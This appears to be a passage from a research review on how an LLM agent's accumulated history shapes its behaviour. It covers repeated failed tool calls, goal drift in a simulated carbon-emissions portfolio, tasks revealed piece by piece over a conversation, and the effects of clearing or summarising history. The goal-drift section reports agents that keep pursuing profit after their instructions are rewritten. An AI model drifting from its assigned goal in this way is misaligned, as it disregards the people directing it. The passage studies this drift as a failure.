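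Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured copying more directly in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model read a history containing a failed tool call and an error message. Among four possible next actions, the average probability of making the failed call again rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Replacing the error with a neutral message stating only that the system had recorded the call still produced 83% of the effect, so most of the harm came from having the call's wording in the history, not from misreading the error.

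The deletion experiment, in which the record prevented repetition, probably gave a different result because of who chose the action. In Gumaan's experiment, the researcher wrote the failed calls, which were mistakes the models would rarely have made unprompted. When one of the models, with half a billion parameters, chose its own actions, deleting its failed calls raised the share of exact repeats from 31% to 80%. The model always took its most probable action, so deleting a failed call restored the earlier input and led to the same mistake. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure lowered exact repeats to 16% but did not improve success on the 24 tasks.

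Within model families, larger models copied less. Gumaan warns against extrapolating this trend to large models, because the estimated size at which the effect would vanish ranges from 20 to 79 billion parameters, depending on which model is left out of the estimate.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined newer models on data-analysis tasks and also found two kinds of repetition. In agents that tended to answer too early, 81% of repeated actions re-checked a result that was still in memory. In agents that tended to stop early, 14% did, and most repeats fetched something that a summary had dropped. GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks of eleven or more. Task length and the amount of computation needed predicted loops well, while the agent's usual habits predicted them no better than chance. This suggests that loops result from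 task difficulty, especially the difficulty of keeping many intermediate values in order.

### Goal drift

An agent can also repeat a policy instead of a single action. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's gradual move away from its assigned goal. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio to reduce carbon emissions. In one setting, they instructed the agent to pursue profit first and switch to low-emission shares once the fund reached a certain size.

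The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs and only sometimes failed to sell a few of them, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

In two further tests, Arike and colleagues tried to separate forgetting from imitation of the past. In the first, they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, which kept the original instructions just as far away. Drift fell sharply in nearly every comparison, so distance alone was not the main cause. In the second, they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings and kept the other messages. Drift grew with the number of such replies, which they take as evidence of pattern-matching, though they call it only suggestive. However, an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, and the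 scoring counted this as complete drift. The test therefore shows that agents imitate their past replies, but not that they adopt a past goal.

Newer models did better when they ran the simulation from the start. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation, with profit as the goal and messages urging the agent to favour the environment. All the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, stayed on their goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Models that reason first were more resistant, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

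The comparison is good evidence that the content of a history can make an agent drift from its goal, because the same models did not drift under the same pressure when they had their own histories. But it doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the portfolio. A model that takes over also inherits the wrong shares, which affect its score until it sells them. In the version with a temporary goal, many models put new money into the right shares but kept the old ones. Unclear instructions can also cause drift. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting when the prompt explicitly counted the shares it already held as part of its budget.

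Another test used each model's own history. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to lowering emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Poor instruction-following does not explain which models failed, because Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the original instructions when a user's message openly contradicted them.

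### Conversations that reveal a task gradually

In ordinary conversations, people often leave out details and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One request is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user mentions the melting only at the end.

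Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the information for a task was split across several messages. Giving the same pieces together in one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so dividing the information into pieces lost little of it. The models often proposed a complete answer before they had all the facts and then built on that answer.

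For two models, the researchers added a final message that restated every piece. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four kinds of task.

| Model | All pieces in one message | Pieces revealed gradually | Revealed gradually, then restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Restating everything the model needs in the last message removes the need to remember or collect the pieces, and it recovered about half of the loss. For GPT-4o, a gap of 14 points remained even with the restatement and an extra attempt. The model's own earlier answers are the most likely cause, but the longer input may also have contributed.

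*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) blames a mismatch between what users mean and what models understand, not a lack of ability. This may well explain the premature answers, but it explains the gap after the restatement less easily, because the request is complete by then.

The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model can later confuse with the user's requirements. In the running-total task, by contrast, the reasoning models ignored their earlier answers, and the user's messages required no assumptions.

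### Clearing the history

Removing old text often helps, but it changes several things at once. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, it kept a correct total for longer. A shorter window hides past errors, but it also shortens the input, and they had shown that length alone hurts smaller models. Their test with planted errors is better evidence about the cause because it kept the length unchanged. Clearing an agent's history also gives it another attempt, which can succeed by luck, so a fair comparison needs a second attempt with the history still in place.

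A fix that fails is also hard to interpret. Summaries increased loops because they removed useful records, which could hide any benefit from removing misleading ones. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, summarising very long histories halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Robots with a compressed language memory did better than robots with a complete list of subtasks, perhaps because their summaries kept the useful information.

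In everyday conversations, a model's earlier replies often matter little to the quality of its later ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange. Quality often matched what the model achieved with the full conversation, while using about an eighth of the context. More than a third of the users' messages made sense without any history. Errors sometimes spread from one reply to the next, but probably not in most conversations, since removing the replies should then have improved average quality.

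History can also change how much work an agent does. *No Reset* (2026) compared leading agents that carried their history from one task to the next with the same agents starting each task without it. Agents with a history wrote 20–60% less text per task, and on programming tasks they inspected 24–32% fewer files and began editing sooner. This may be sensible in a familiar code base, or the agents may be relying on methods that worked earlier by chance. Extending the context window to a million tokens lowered the accuracy of every leading model on those tasks, but a longer window adds old errors, useful facts and irrelevant text all at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

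Training can remove most of the decline in performance that occurs when a task is revealed gradually over a conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond in such conversations as they would if they had received all the information at once. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The training used no stronger teacher, only practice with such histories, so the models already had the ability to solve the tasks.
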